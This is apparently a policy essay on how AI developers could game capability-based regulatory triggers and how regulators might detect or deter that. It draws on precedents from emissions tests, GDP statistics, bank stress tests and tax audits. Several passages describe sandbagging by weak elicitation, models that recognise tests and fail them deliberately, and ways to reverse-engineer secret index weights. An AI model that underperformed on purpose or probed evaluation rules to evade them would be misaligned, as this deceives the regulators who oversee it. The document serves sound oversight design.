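Part of the gap has innocent causes. Laboratory testers turn off air conditioning and entertainment systems, which use energy on the road, and some fuel-saving technology works better in the test than in traffic. But the studies that Tietge and colleagues reviewed attribute most of the growth in the gap to carmakers optimising for the test and using its loopholes. For example, laboratories simulated air and rolling resistance using values that the carmaker submitted, and independent organisations measured higher values. By one estimate, this difference accounts for more than a third of the whole gap.

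The ICCT first reported a growing gap between cars' official and real-world CO2 emissions in 2012. The EU began introducing a more realistic test in 2017, which reduced the gap but didn't close it. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used readings from fuel meters that new cars must now carry. Across about 8 million cars registered between 2021 and 2023, the gap for cars without a plug rose from 18% to 19%. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official figure, mainly because the test assumes that people drive them on electricity far more than they do. A regulator's wrong assumption can therefore create a much larger gap than years of gaming.

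The Volkswagen scandal involved a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, and outright fraud. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), engineers at West Virginia University, tested three diesel cars on American roads with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen exceeded the legal standard by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The Volkswagens had software that detected official tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

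Even with gaps that large, proof of cheating took another 16 months. American regulators repeatedly asked Volkswagen to explain the difference, according to an account of the criminal complaint in Automotive Fleet. After the road tests became public, one employee wrote to a colleague, "It should first be decided whether we are honest." Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The cars involved were from model years 2009 to 2015. An AI developer that lowered its scores by a few points would leave a far less suspicious gap.

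### Reported growth and night-time lights

Governments like to report strong economic growth, and in many countries they also control the office that calculates it. Satellites provide a separate indicator, because places usually become brighter at night as their economies grow. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used this to look for exaggeration in autocracies. The method fits an equation of the form

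ln(GDP) = a × ln(lights) + b × ln(lights) × autocracy + c × autocracy + country and year effects

If b is above zero, the same growth in lights goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Across 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, b was clearly positive. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, gives the example of a government reporting 2.7% growth when the true rate is 2%.

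*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), an earlier draft, tested several reasons why an autocracy's economy might produce less light for each unit of growth, such as having more heavy industry or fewer people with electricity. It found that they didn't account for the gap. The gap was also larger before elections and in years of weak growth, when a government has more reason to exaggerate.

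Among the parts of GDP, the gap appeared in investment and government spending, which depend on the government's own figures. It didn't appear in exports and imports, which trading partners also record, or in household consumption, which surveys can check. In *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (2022), a Harris School of Public Policy interview, Martinez said that autocratic governments avoid inflating data that third parties can validate. AI developers subject to a regulatory trigger might similarly game only the tests that nobody else can repeat.

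Poor countries can get grants and cheap loans from the International Development Association, part of the World Bank, until their national income passes a set threshold. In the draft, among countries that were eligible at first, the gap appeared only after they had passed the threshold. Before that, reporting higher income would have brought them closer to losing aid. This is consistent with governments changing how they report when their incentives change, but it doesn't show that anyone understated income. Martinez does cite a 2017 study by Kerner and colleagues that found manipulation around the threshold in countries that depended heavily on aid.

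The satellite method works for averages over many countries and years. Gibson, an economist who works with the same kind of data, warns that errors in measuring light can make estimated effects on growth quite inaccurate. For a single country in a single year, the errors could easily be larger than the exaggeration. A regulator would face this harder problem because it has to decide about one model from one company.

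### Ways around the alarm

The cost of 75 in the worked example assumes that the developer pays separately to lower each score. But weak elicitation can lower all three at once, and they may then keep their usual relation to each other, much as the two Texas tests agreed. To fix this, the alarm needs an indicator that doesn't depend on the developer's testers, such as pretraining loss. However, OpenAI's o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o and an AECI 22 points higher, so the alarm would have to allow for very large honest differences.

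A developer could also widen the gap slowly. In the German data on carbon dioxide, the difference between official and real emissions grew from 7% to 37% in 16 years, but never by more than about 4 percentage points in one year. An alarm that allowed a change of 5 points from the year before would never have sounded. A regulator can prevent this by measuring the usual relation between the indicators before the trigger exists and keeping that baseline. In AI, however, the relation between tests also changes for reasons other than gaming, so a baseline from 2026 might be misleading by 2028.

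If a developer leaves out a component, it can't be compared with the others. A regulator can sound the alarm when a score is missing, but it is harder to notice that part of a test was left out. Klein and colleagues mention evidence that Texas excluded a growing share of pupils with disabilities from NAEP, which may have inflated even the modest gains on that test. Kentucky faced the same suspicion about its 1998 reading scores. Hoff (1999) reports in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's own test, and concluded that the gains were as large as first reported. The state test, which had rewards attached, therefore helped confirm a result from NAEP, which had none. An AI developer could exclude tasks on which the software crashed, so a regulator would need the complete list of attempts.

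The independent indicator may not stay independent once regulators depend on it. The European Commission must assess whether it can use readings from the fuel meters in European cars to adjust each carmaker's results from 2030 if the gap grows. But carmakers have to demonstrate that the meters are accurate, and they collect many of the readings when cars come in for repair. From November 2026, new models must send the data to the manufacturer wirelessly. ICCT's *Coming back to reality* (2022) stressed that regulators need accurate readings before they can rely on the meters.

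Lobbying is another way to weaken the comparison. In 2025, the EU corrected its assumption about how far people drive plug-in hybrids on electricity, and it planned a further correction for 2027. A preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections, according to newmobility.news' *PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real-world conditions* (2026).

One response is to keep some indicators free of any legal consequence. NAEP was useful largely because schools had little reason to care about it, and the German drivers' website can still serve as a check on the official meters. But the website and the meters differ even without gaming. The recent gap is 11% to 12% in the website's data and 18% to 19% in the meters' data, so a tolerance of 5 percentage points between them would have produced a false alarm.

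Such innocent gaps give a dishonest developer an excuse, and frequent false alarms lead officials to ignore real ones. Suppose the prediction errors for honest scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the tolerance is 2 points. A single comparison then gives a false alarm about 4.6% of the time. If the regulator makes 20 independent comparisons for each model, about 61% of honest models will set off at least one alarm. Raising the tolerance to 3 points reduces that to about 5%, but the developer in the earlier example can now lower its index by 2.4 points without setting off the alarm, which is enough to take a model from 72 to below 70.

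The regulator can reduce false alarms without allowing more gaming if it ignores gaps in the harmless direction and counts only those where the developer's own results are lower than the independent ones imply. In the same example, this cuts the share of honest models with a false alarm from 61% to about 37%.

It would help more to know whether gaps are larger when the incentive to game is stronger. Martinez found larger gaps before elections, and the bank researchers found larger year-end falls close to a threshold. If models just below a trigger had unusually low scores on their developers' own tests, innocent causes would not explain it well. But with so few frontier developers, collecting enough cases could take years.

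### Which AI indicators could be independent?

A developer has more control over any AI indicator than a government has over a satellite image. The main candidates differ in what protects them from gaming and in what they would miss.

| Indicator | What discourages a developer from lowering it | How a developer could still influence it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Lost sales | Prices, bundling, sales through partners | Internal models; skills few customers pay for |
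| Usage | Lost customers | Usage limits, free offers, sending requests to another model | Internal models; rare but dangerous uses |
| Incident records | Victims and researchers can speak publicly | Narrow definitions, late reports | Abilities nobody has misused yet |
| Tests by outsiders | Outsiders choose the questions and the effort | Limited access, a weaker version, choice of testers | Deliberate failure by a model that recognises the test |

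Revenue is harder to game downward than any benchmark. A company that cut its sales to make a model look weak would do itself much of the harm it feared from the trigger. California's law already uses company revenue, so regulators have a reason to collect the figure. But revenue is an imprecise guide to a model's index, because it also depends on price, marketing and the computing capacity available to serve customers, and most of it arrives months after a release. If it predicted the index only to within 20 points, the earlier formula would let a developer hide all 20, because revenue isn't part of the index and so has zero weight.

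Usage has similar problems but allows finer comparisons. If many programmers switched to a model that had a mediocre programming score and wasn't unusually cheap, a regulator would have good reason to test the model again. Cloud companies and resellers hold some of the usage records, so the developer isn't the only source. But a developer can cap how much customers use a model, and neither revenue nor usage would reveal much about a model's ability to help make biological weapons, because so few customers pay for that knowledge.

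Incident records, by contrast, concern harm directly. They are too loosely related to capability for a numerical tolerance, since a strong model with good safeguards may cause fewer incidents than a weak one without them. But a single incident can still refute a low score, for example if a developer reported that its agents were poor at hacking and they then broke into another company's computers. This works only if the incident is recorded, and the Hugging Face attack fell below California's reporting threshold.

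Tests by outsiders are the best candidate, especially if the outsiders repeat the developer's own test. Comparing two teams' scores on the same biology questions allows a much smaller tolerance than comparing a biology score with a programming score, because it doesn't require an assumption about how the two subjects' scores normally move together. Similarly, independent measurements of cars' air and rolling resistance identified one input that carmakers had understated, whereas the comparison with road driving combined the effect of that input with those of air conditioning and everything else. If an outside team gets 70% on a test where the developer reported 55%, using the same model and tools, weak elicitation is the obvious first explanation to check.

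This works only if the outsiders have the same access as the developer's own staff. A developer could give them the public version of a model, which refuses many questions about pathogens, and their score would be low too. The two scores would agree, so the alarm would not go off. A short deadline could have the same effect. Outside testers also depend on developers for future access, a problem METR raised about its own work with Anthropic.

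The engineers found Volkswagen's excess emissions by measuring the cars in ordinary driving. Repeating the official test would not have revealed them, because the software would have recognised the test. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to examine a sample of what a model does for real customers and compare it with the reported scores. The developer of a model sold as an online service holds most of those records and would have to share them, and customers would have to accept that somebody else might read their requests.

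## Do undisclosed weights resist gaming better?

Undisclosed weights are slightly harder to game than published ones, mainly when a developer can't guess them. The advantage shrinks each time the regulator publishes a result, and it disappears if the developer can easily lower all its scores together. Bank and tax regulators in the United States have long relied on secret formulas, but the Federal Reserve is now giving up its secrecy.

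### Hiding the questions, the weights or the trigger

Secret test questions stop developers from training a model on the answers, but they do little against a developer that wants a low score. If the weights and the trigger are secret, that developer doesn't know which scores matter most or how far the index has to fall. This only works if they are kept secret from the developer itself. Anthropic, for example, knows the components of its AECI, even though outsiders don't.

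A secret trigger can reduce gaming or increase it, depending on the stakes. In the model with an index of 72 and cost factors of 1, 1 and 4, lowering the index by d points costs d²/0.7. If the developer knows that the trigger is 70, it lowers the index by just over 2 points, at a cost of about 6. If it knows only that the trigger is equally likely to be anywhere from 65 to 75, and staying below the trigger is worth 35.7, each point of reduction raises its chance of doing so by 10 percentage points, which is worth 3.57. The developer stops at 1.25 points, beyond which the marginal cost exceeds 3.57 per point, and has a 42.5% chance of staying below the trigger.

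If escape is worth four times as much, the same calculation gives a fall of 5 points, more than twice what a published trigger would have required. A developer whose model scores 68 also has a reason to lower its index, which it would not have if it knew the trigger was 70. The regulator also loses a sign of gaming, because a published trigger tends to produce a cluster of models just below it, while a secret one spreads the gaming out.

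A trigger is also hard to keep secret if the index values are public. Once a model with an index of 68 isn't regulated and another with 71 is, anyone can tell roughly where the trigger is.

### How much a wrong guess costs the developer

With the original weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for programming, mathematics and biology, the developer could lower its index by 5 points for 35.7. Suppose it has the same budget but doesn't know the weights, so it guesses that they are equal. Its best plan is then to lower programming and mathematics by 5.6 points each and biology by 1.4. With the true weights, the index falls by

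0.5 × 5.6 + 0.3 × 5.6 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 4.8 points

The secret has saved the regulator 0.2 points. The same plan does worse if the true weights are far from equal.

| True weights (programming, mathematics, biology) | Fall if the developer knows them | Fall if it guesses equal weights | Extra cost of the wrong guess, for the same fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 9% |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 1% |
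| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 153% |

In general, if the true weights are wᵢ, the guesses are gᵢ and the cost factors are cᵢ, the developer achieves this share of the fall it could have had:

Σ(wᵢgᵢ/cᵢ) / √(Σ(wᵢ²/cᵢ) × Σ(gᵢ²/cᵢ))

The share is 96% in the first row of the table and 63% in the last. A guess therefore only has to be roughly right, and errors about components that are hard to move hardly matter unless those components have a large weight.

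Much of the protection in the last row comes from having an outside laboratory run the biology test, which carries most of the weight, rather than from secrecy. Even a developer that knows the weights can lower the index by only 3.6 points. If the developer ran that test itself and the cost factors were 4, 4 and 1, it could guess equal weights, lower its biology score most, and still achieve 86% of the possible fall.

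Weights may be hard to justify if developers can't easily guess them. A regulator that worries mainly about biological weapons has an obvious reason to give biology a large weight, and developers can infer this from its speeches. The regulator could surprise them by giving biology a small weight, but the index would then give poor warning.

A developer can also avoid guessing the weights by lowering every score by 5 points, since any weighted average of the scores then falls by exactly 5 points. Lowering each score separately costs 75, the same as under a divergence alarm with no tolerance. Secret weights don't protect against weak elicitation, which lowers every score at once at very little cost.

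### How the weights leak

Suppose the regulator keeps the weights secret but publishes each model's index. The component scores are public too, as most benchmark scores are today.

| Model | Programming | Mathematics | Biology | Published index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 20 | 46 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 60 | 62 |
| C | 50 | 80 | 40 | 57 |

Each row is an equation in the three unknown weights. After dividing the first by 20 and the others by 10, they are

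3w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃ = 2.3

7w₁ + 5w₂ + 6w₃ = 6.2

5w₁ + 8w₂ + 4w₃ = 5.7

The first equation gives w₃ = 2.3 − 3w₁ − 2w₂. Substituting this into the third equation cancels w₂ and leaves 9.2 − 7w₁ = 5.7, so w₁ = 0.5. The second equation then gives w₂ = 0.3, and the first gives w₃ = 0.2. A reader can therefore calculate the exact weights from the three published results, or from two if they know that the weights add up to 1.

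Rounding each index to a whole number barely helps the regulator, because the calculation still gives every weight to within about 0.03. An index with more components takes more results to solve, about 20 for 20 components, but Epoch AI's public index already covers 264 models. That index isn't a plain weighted sum, so the algebra would be harder, but a developer could estimate how much each score mattered in much the same way.

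The regulator could instead announce only whether each model set off the trigger. Suppose everyone knows that the trigger is 60. Model A's result rules out no realistic weighting, because its highest score is 60 and any realistic weighting would keep its index below that. Model B sets off the trigger, which is possible only if programming has at least as much weight as mathematics. Model C doesn't, which rules out some weightings that favour mathematics. Together the three announcements eliminate about 53% of all possible weightings, whereas the three index values eliminated all but one.

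Yes-or-no answers reveal the weights and trigger much faster if the developer can choose what to submit. Take the model with scores of 80, 70 and 55, and suppose its developer knows neither the weights nor the trigger. The developer submits versions with lower and lower programming scores until the answer changes, after a fall of 4 points. For mathematics the answer changes after a fall of 6.7 points, and for biology after 10. The weights must be in proportion to 1/4, 1/6.7 and 1/10, which makes them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The developer can then calculate that the trigger is 70.

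Repeatedly halving a range of 16 points finds each turning point to within half a point in five tests, so 15 tests reveal the approximate weights. That is fewer than the 27 private versions that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. A regulator could prevent this probing by limiting submissions, or by counting the highest score from any version of a model. Developers would then learn about the weights only as fast as they released new models, though they could still pool what they learned.

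Undisclosed weights can also leak. The officials and contractors who compute the index know its weights, and some of them may later work for a developer. A leak to a single company would be worse than publication, because that company could game the index while its competitors had to guess.

### When secrecy works in theory

Economists have studied the choice between clear and vague rules in settings from speeding to school exams. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2004) starts with police who can watch only part of a road. If they announce where they are, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they keep this secret, drivers weigh the fine against the chance of getting caught on any stretch. Secrecy is better when police are plentiful or fines are high, because drivers then obey the limit everywhere. With few police and low fines, drivers ignore a hidden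 patrol, so announcing its location is better because drivers at least slow down on that stretch.

The same arithmetic applies to a regulator that can afford to have outsiders repeat only 3 of 20 AI tests. Suppose a developer gains 1 from lowering a score and pays a fine if an outside test exposes it. If the regulator keeps its choice of tests secret, each score has a 15% chance of being checked. A fine of 10 then costs the developer an average of 1.5 per lowered score, which is more than the gain, so it reports all 20 scores honestly. A fine of 5 costs an average of only 0.75, so the developer lowers all 20. A regulator with weak penalties should therefore announce which three tests it will repeat, so that at least those scores are honest, and choose the ones that measure the danger most directly.

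The published version of *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) concludes that teachers should announce the exact requirements of a test to pupils who find learning costly, because these pupils would give up if they had to prepare for everything. Pupils who learn easily are better off knowing less about what the test will cover, since they will then study the whole subject.

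In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018), agents know both of their tasks but not which will earn more, whereas Lazear's pupils don't know what the test will cover. Each agent also knows which task is easier, while the employer doesn't. Under a transparent pay scheme, the agent concentrates on the easier task. Suppose instead that a coin toss will decide which task gets a weight of 0.7 and which gets 0.3. Ten units of effort on one task then earn either 7 or 3, while five units on each earn 5 for certain. An agent who dislikes risk will tend to split the effort, even if one task is somewhat easier.

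Ederer and colleagues find that such an opaque scheme is sometimes better than any transparent one, but it exposes the agent to more risk. The benefit depends on the agent disliking risk, because an agent who cared only about average earnings would still concentrate on the easier task.

Secret weights would have the same balancing effect on a developer. A developer that needs its index to fall by 5 points can lower one score by 10 and hope that score has a large weight, or lower both by 5 and be sure the index falls enough. An employer wants balanced effort, but a regulator has no reason to want balanced gaming. Although balanced gaming takes the developer more effort, it also removes the disagreement between scores that a divergence alarm is meant to detect.

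Secrecy can also make a rule less accurate, as Ghalme and colleagues show in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021). They study rules that classify people who can alter their own data, such as applicants for credit. Their "price of opacity" is the error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when the rule is public, so a positive price means the rule is more accurate when published.

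Suppose that models with a true index of 70 or more are dangerous, and that every developer can lower its index by up to 5 points and will do so if it expects to escape the trigger. A regulator that knows this can publish a trigger of 65. All the safe models can then get below it and none of the dangerous ones can, so the rule makes no mistakes. If the regulator instead keeps the trigger of 65 secret and developers guess that it is 68, models between 65 and 68 stay where they are, and models between 68 and 70 drop to just below 68. All of these models are safe, but they still set off the trigger.

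A public rule doesn't have to be perfect for opacity to make it worse. If the public rule misclassifies 5% of cases, and wrong guesses about a secret version change the result in 15% of cases, then at most 5% can change from wrong to right, so at least 10% must change from right to wrong. More generally, opacity makes the rule worse whenever it changes more than twice as many results as the public rule gets wrong.

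For AI, the weak point of this argument is that the regulator has to know how far developers can lower their scores. The published trigger of 65 also works only if every developer games. An honest developer with a safe model at 67 would set it off, while a competitor with a model at 69 would escape by gaming its score. Also, the extra mistakes under secrecy in the example are false alarms, which a warning system can tolerate more easily than missed dangers.

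*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) examines the harm that fear of false alarms does in bank regulation. In the paper's setting, a bank that knows the regulator's model will game it, but a bank that doesn't know the model may avoid investments that would benefit society, for fear of failing the test. Suppose some new lending would earn a bank 10, and failing would cost it 40. If the bank thinks there is a 30% chance that the lending would make it fail, the expected loss from failing is 12, which is more than the 10 it would earn. The bank therefore doesn't lend, even if it would have passed.

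The regulator can fix this by making the test easier. If the chance of failing drops to 20%, the expected loss is 8 and the bank lends. Leitner and Williams find that disclosing part of the model can still be better, for example when banks have a high appetite for risk or when a shortage of capital would do little damage. Similarly, an AI developer might hold back a harmless improvement in mathematics because it could set off a trigger. Raising the trigger would solve that problem, but more of the dangerous models would also avoid regulation.

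### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

Leitner and Williams had a real test in mind. Every year the Federal Reserve, or Fed, estimates how the largest American banks would fare in an imaginary severe recession. It feeds data about each bank into 21 component models, which together project the bank's capital over nine quarters. Since 2020, the result has set part of the bank's legal capital requirement, the stress capital buffer:

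buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

The minimum buffer is 2.5%. If a bank's capital ratio starts at 12% and falls to 9% in the projection, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5%, its buffer is 3.5%. Banks want their projected losses to look small, much as a developer whose model could trigger regulation wants the model to look weak.

Until 2018 the Fed gave only a broad description of its stress-test models, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). From 2019 it also published some equations and key variables, and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios. Michael Barr, a Fed governor and its former head of supervision, defended this partial secrecy in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), where he compared full disclosure to handing out the questions before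 an exam.

Partial secrecy didn't stop banks from gaming the test. Barr describes how some banks in the late 2010s bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. They reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but would have given little protection in a real downturn, when they would have become prohibitively expensive to renew. The banks could do this without the Fed's coefficients because they knew the test would involve a deep recession. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice by looking at what the banks were doing.

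In December 2024, banking trade groups sued the Fed. According to American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*, they argued that if the stress test sets a binding capital requirement, the Fed should have to propose the rules in public and consider comments on them. Barr says the Fed promised to disclose its models in anticipation of the lawsuit and in response to it.

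Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, also argues that outsiders cannot check how well confidential models work, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to show that inaccurate models could misdirect banks' resources. Similarly, if an AI index were secret, fewer people would be able to notice that the regulator had made an arithmetic error or included a broken benchmark.

The Fed voted 6–1 in October 2025 to propose full disclosure of its stress test models, as ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025) reported. It published the models' equations, variables and coefficients with the proposal. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) lists the expected benefits, including better models through outside criticism, fewer surprises for banks and more confidence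 that the tests are fair. The Fed also acknowledged that banks could more easily adjust their business to minimise their capital requirements, and that many might move into the same activities because the models underestimate the risk of those activities. It judged that the benefits justified these drawbacks.

In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025), who cast the only vote against the proposals, predicted more window dressing and pointed out that the Fed hadn't tried to estimate how much gaming would lower banks' capital. Barr also expected public comment to ratchet capital requirements down, because banks would object to every assumption that raised their requirements and keep quiet about those that lowered them. Even if the comments showed that secrecy had been better, the Fed couldn't undo the disclosure without materially changing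 the models.

Some of Barr's objections concern changes to the models rather than their publication. Barr said that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in recent tests. The Fed expected changes to the model that projects banks' revenue to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, since the revenue model relies on the banks' own estimates.

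In February 2026 the Fed froze banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models (Federal Reserve, 2026). In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) called the freeze an example of the stagnation that public comment would cause. The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by a 6–1 vote (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will now ask for comments every year on the imaginary recession and on any material change to the models.

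The final rules keep some obstacles to gaming. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count, according to a Chinese news report (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's results over two years, so a bank that looks safe for only one test will get half the benefit. The Fed expects its changes to cut yearly swings in requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level.

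Timing can also make gaming harder. The 2025 proposal moved the date of the balance sheets in the test from 31 December to 30 September, so that the Fed could publish the recession for comment after that date, when banks can no longer adjust those balance sheets. The drawback is that the data are three months older. The models remain public throughout the year, however, so banks can still avoid the kinds of asset for which the models project large losses.

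Nobody can yet say how much gaming the disclosure will cause, and the effect will be hard to measure because the models are changing at the same time. Barr would have preferred to keep the tests secret and stop using them to set capital requirements, which would remove the banks' legal complaint and much of their reason to game. The equivalent for an AI index would be to use it to decide where officials should look, without attaching any duty to the number.

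### The secret tax-audit formula

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used a secret score in that way for decades. The score, known as DIF, predicts how likely an audit of an individual tax return is to change the tax bill. The IRS developed the formula from detailed audits of a random sample of returns. The highest-scoring returns become candidates for an audit, although the IRS also selects returns in other ways.

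Congress has provided that no law requires disclosure of the "standards used or to be used for the selection of returns". According to Tax Notes' *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019), IRS lawyers advised that this provision covers a DIF score and that the IRS could withhold the score even in a court case.

The IRS formula is a closer match for a trigger than a leaderboard is, because taxpayers have a reason to lower their scores. Most of them see only whether the IRS audited their own return, which is like the "triggered" or "not triggered" case above. According to a blog post, *What would you do if you were a statistician* (2011), the statistician Amir Aczel reverse-engineered the formula after an audit and published the result in a 1995 book. Outsiders can't check how close Aczel came, because the IRS has never published the formula.

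The tax audit formula has some advantages that an AI index would lack. Tax returns are confidential, so a taxpayer can't compare thousands of other people's returns with their audit results. AI developers publish many of their scores, and there are few enough companies that everyone can follow every case.

A high DIF score also has a milder consequence than the Fed's secret models, which fed directly into a binding requirement. It leads to an audit, in which the taxpayer can produce records and argue, and public tax law decides the outcome. That makes the lack of notice easier to defend. The same would be true of a secret AI index that led only to an inspection. If the index could block a release, the developer would have a strong complaint that it had no way of knowing what the law required.

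If the selection formula is secret, an official could still spare a friend or target an opponent and blame the formula. One remedy is to let an outside inspector examine it. For example, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) has reviewed how the IRS selects individual returns for audit, paying particular attention to the DIF method. The public then has to trust the inspector instead of the IRS, but the inspector doesn't choose whom to audit.

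### Committing to the weights in advance

A regulator with secret weights could also change them after seeing the scores. An official who wanted to help the developer in the example could move 0.2 of the weight from programming to biology, lowering the index from 72 to 67, and claim that the new weights were the original ones. Managers at the World Bank had staff calculate how changes of method would affect China's rank, and a secret method would have made that easier to hide.

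Cryptography offers a partial solution. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Anyone who has the file can recompute the string, but with a secure hash function nobody has a practical way to work back to the file or to make a different file with the same string. The regulator could use it as follows:

1. In January, it writes the weights, the trigger, the list of tests and a long random number into a file.
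2. It publishes the hash of the file and keeps the file secret.
3. During the year, it uses the weights to compute each model's index.
4. In December, it publishes the file, and anyone can check that the hash matches.

The random number is essential. If the three weights are multiples of 0.05 that add up to 1, only 231 sets are possible. Without the random number, a developer that knew the rest of the file could hash all 231 versions in well under a second and see which one matched.

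This procedure proves that the regulator didn't change the weights during the year, and it lets outsiders check the year's results afterwards. That answers part of Kupiec's complaint, although a developer wrongly delayed in March would have to wait until December to prove it. The procedure can't show that the weights were sensible or that nobody leaked them to a favoured company. It also doesn't stop developers from solving for the weights if the regulator publishes index values before December.

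The regulator would have to choose new weights each December, and small changes wouldn't reduce gaming much. If the weights moved from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, a developer that kept using the old ones would still get 94% of the possible fall in the index. Large changes would make the index hard to compare from year to year, so the regulator would need to recompute old results with the new weights and reset the trigger.

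The regulator could draw the weights in public after developers had submitted their final scores, so there would be no secret to leak. The Fed's change of date uses the same principle, because banks see the recession only after their balance sheets are fixed. To still give developers some notice, the regulator could announce in advance that every weight would be at least 0.2.

Chance would then decide some cases. With that minimum, the example model's index could be anywhere from 63 to 73 depending on the draw, so the same model might or might not reach a trigger of 70. A developer would find it hard to accept a blocked release on that basis, but would have less reason to object if the draw decided only which models were inspected more closely.

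## What else makes gaming cost more?

Regulators can deter gaming without keeping anything secret. They can publish index weights that discourage it, phase in duties instead of imposing them all at one trigger, place outside testers in the companies, and punish false reports. They can also measure the computation that goes into a model. Most of these methods work only if someone outside the company can see what happened inside it.

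### Weights that discourage gaming

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a decision-maker who reacts to a score that people can manipulate, such as a bank using credit scores. In their model, the score is

x = η + mβγ

Here η is the score without gaming, γ is a person's skill at gaming, m is how easy the score is to move, and β is how strongly the decision depends on the score. People in the model want high scores, but the same arithmetic applies, with a minus sign, to AI developers that want low ones.

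The harm comes from differences in how much developers game the index, because a low index could then mean either a weak model or a developer that is good at gaming. If every developer lowered its index by the same amount, the regulator could add that amount back. Developers also game the index more when the regulator relies on it more, which makes it less informative.

Suppose the true capabilities of models have a standard deviation of 5 index points. If the regulator took the index at face value (β = 1), differences in gaming would add scatter with the same standard deviation. If gaming skill is unrelated to capability, the average squared error, as a share of the variance in capability, is

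(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from reacting too weakly to real differences, and the second is the error from gaming.

| How the regulator chooses β | β | Typical error, in index points |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the index | 0 | 5.0 |
| Takes the index at face value | 1 | 5.0 |
| Keeps re-estimating β from the latest scores until it settles | 0.68 | 2.8 |
| Commits in advance to the best value | 0.59 | 2.7 |

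Taking the index at face value is as bad as ignoring it. Re-estimating produces most of the improvement in this example, and commitment adds a little more.

The commitment is hard to keep because, once developers have adapted to a β of 0.59, the regulator could reduce its error to about 2.5 by switching to 0.74. But if developers expected the switch, they would game more, and the error would end up at 2.8. The regulator therefore has to stick to a rule that looks too weak for the data it has, perhaps by having the legislature write β into law.

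The advice can reverse if more capable models are also better at scoring low, as the sandbagging experiments suggest. Gaming then narrows the gap between the scores of strong and weak models, and the regulator may have to react more strongly to compensate. In the model, this happens if the correlation between capability and gaming skill is more than twice the ratio of the two standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.2, the best β is slightly above 1.

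*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) extends the question to scores with several components. The most accurate scoring rule gives some components less weight to discourage distortion, and gives others more so that the score is still right on average.

Suppose an index has two equally good biology tests with weights of 0.1 each, one run by the developer and the other by an outside laboratory. The regulator lowers the weight of the developer's test to 0.05 and raises the weight of the laboratory's test to 0.15. A model that scores 55 on both has the same index as before, but lowering its score on the developer's test by 10 points now lowers the index by half a point instead of one point. The change makes the index somewhat less accurate. If the two tests have equal and independent random errors, their combined error rises by about 12%. The method also needs two tests of the same ability,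 because moving weight from biology to programming would make the index a poorer warning about biological weapons.

Ball finds that the decision-maker does better seeing only this score than seeing all the components, because hiding the components limits the temptation to re-estimate. Hiding them would be hard for AI, where many component scores are public, and a divergence alarm couldn't work without them.

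### Gradual steps and averages

With a single trigger, the regulator reacts strongly to a small change in the index, since a model scoring 70 faces the full burden that a model scoring 69.9 avoids. In the running example, a developer that would save 35.7 by escaping the trigger games any model up to 5 points above it. Suppose the regulator instead phases in the same burden evenly between 65 and 75, for example by requiring more days of outside testing for each extra point. Each point of gaming then saves 3.57, so developers stop at 1.25 points, as they did with a secret trigger at the same stakes.

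If models are evenly spaced along the scale, the total number of points lost to gaming is the same under both rules. But the largest distortion falls from 5 points to 1.25. If developers have similar costs, nearly all models in the range have the same distortion, so the regulator can correct for it. The drawbacks are that models between 65 and 70 now face some duties, and that a regulator can't phase in a decision to block a release.

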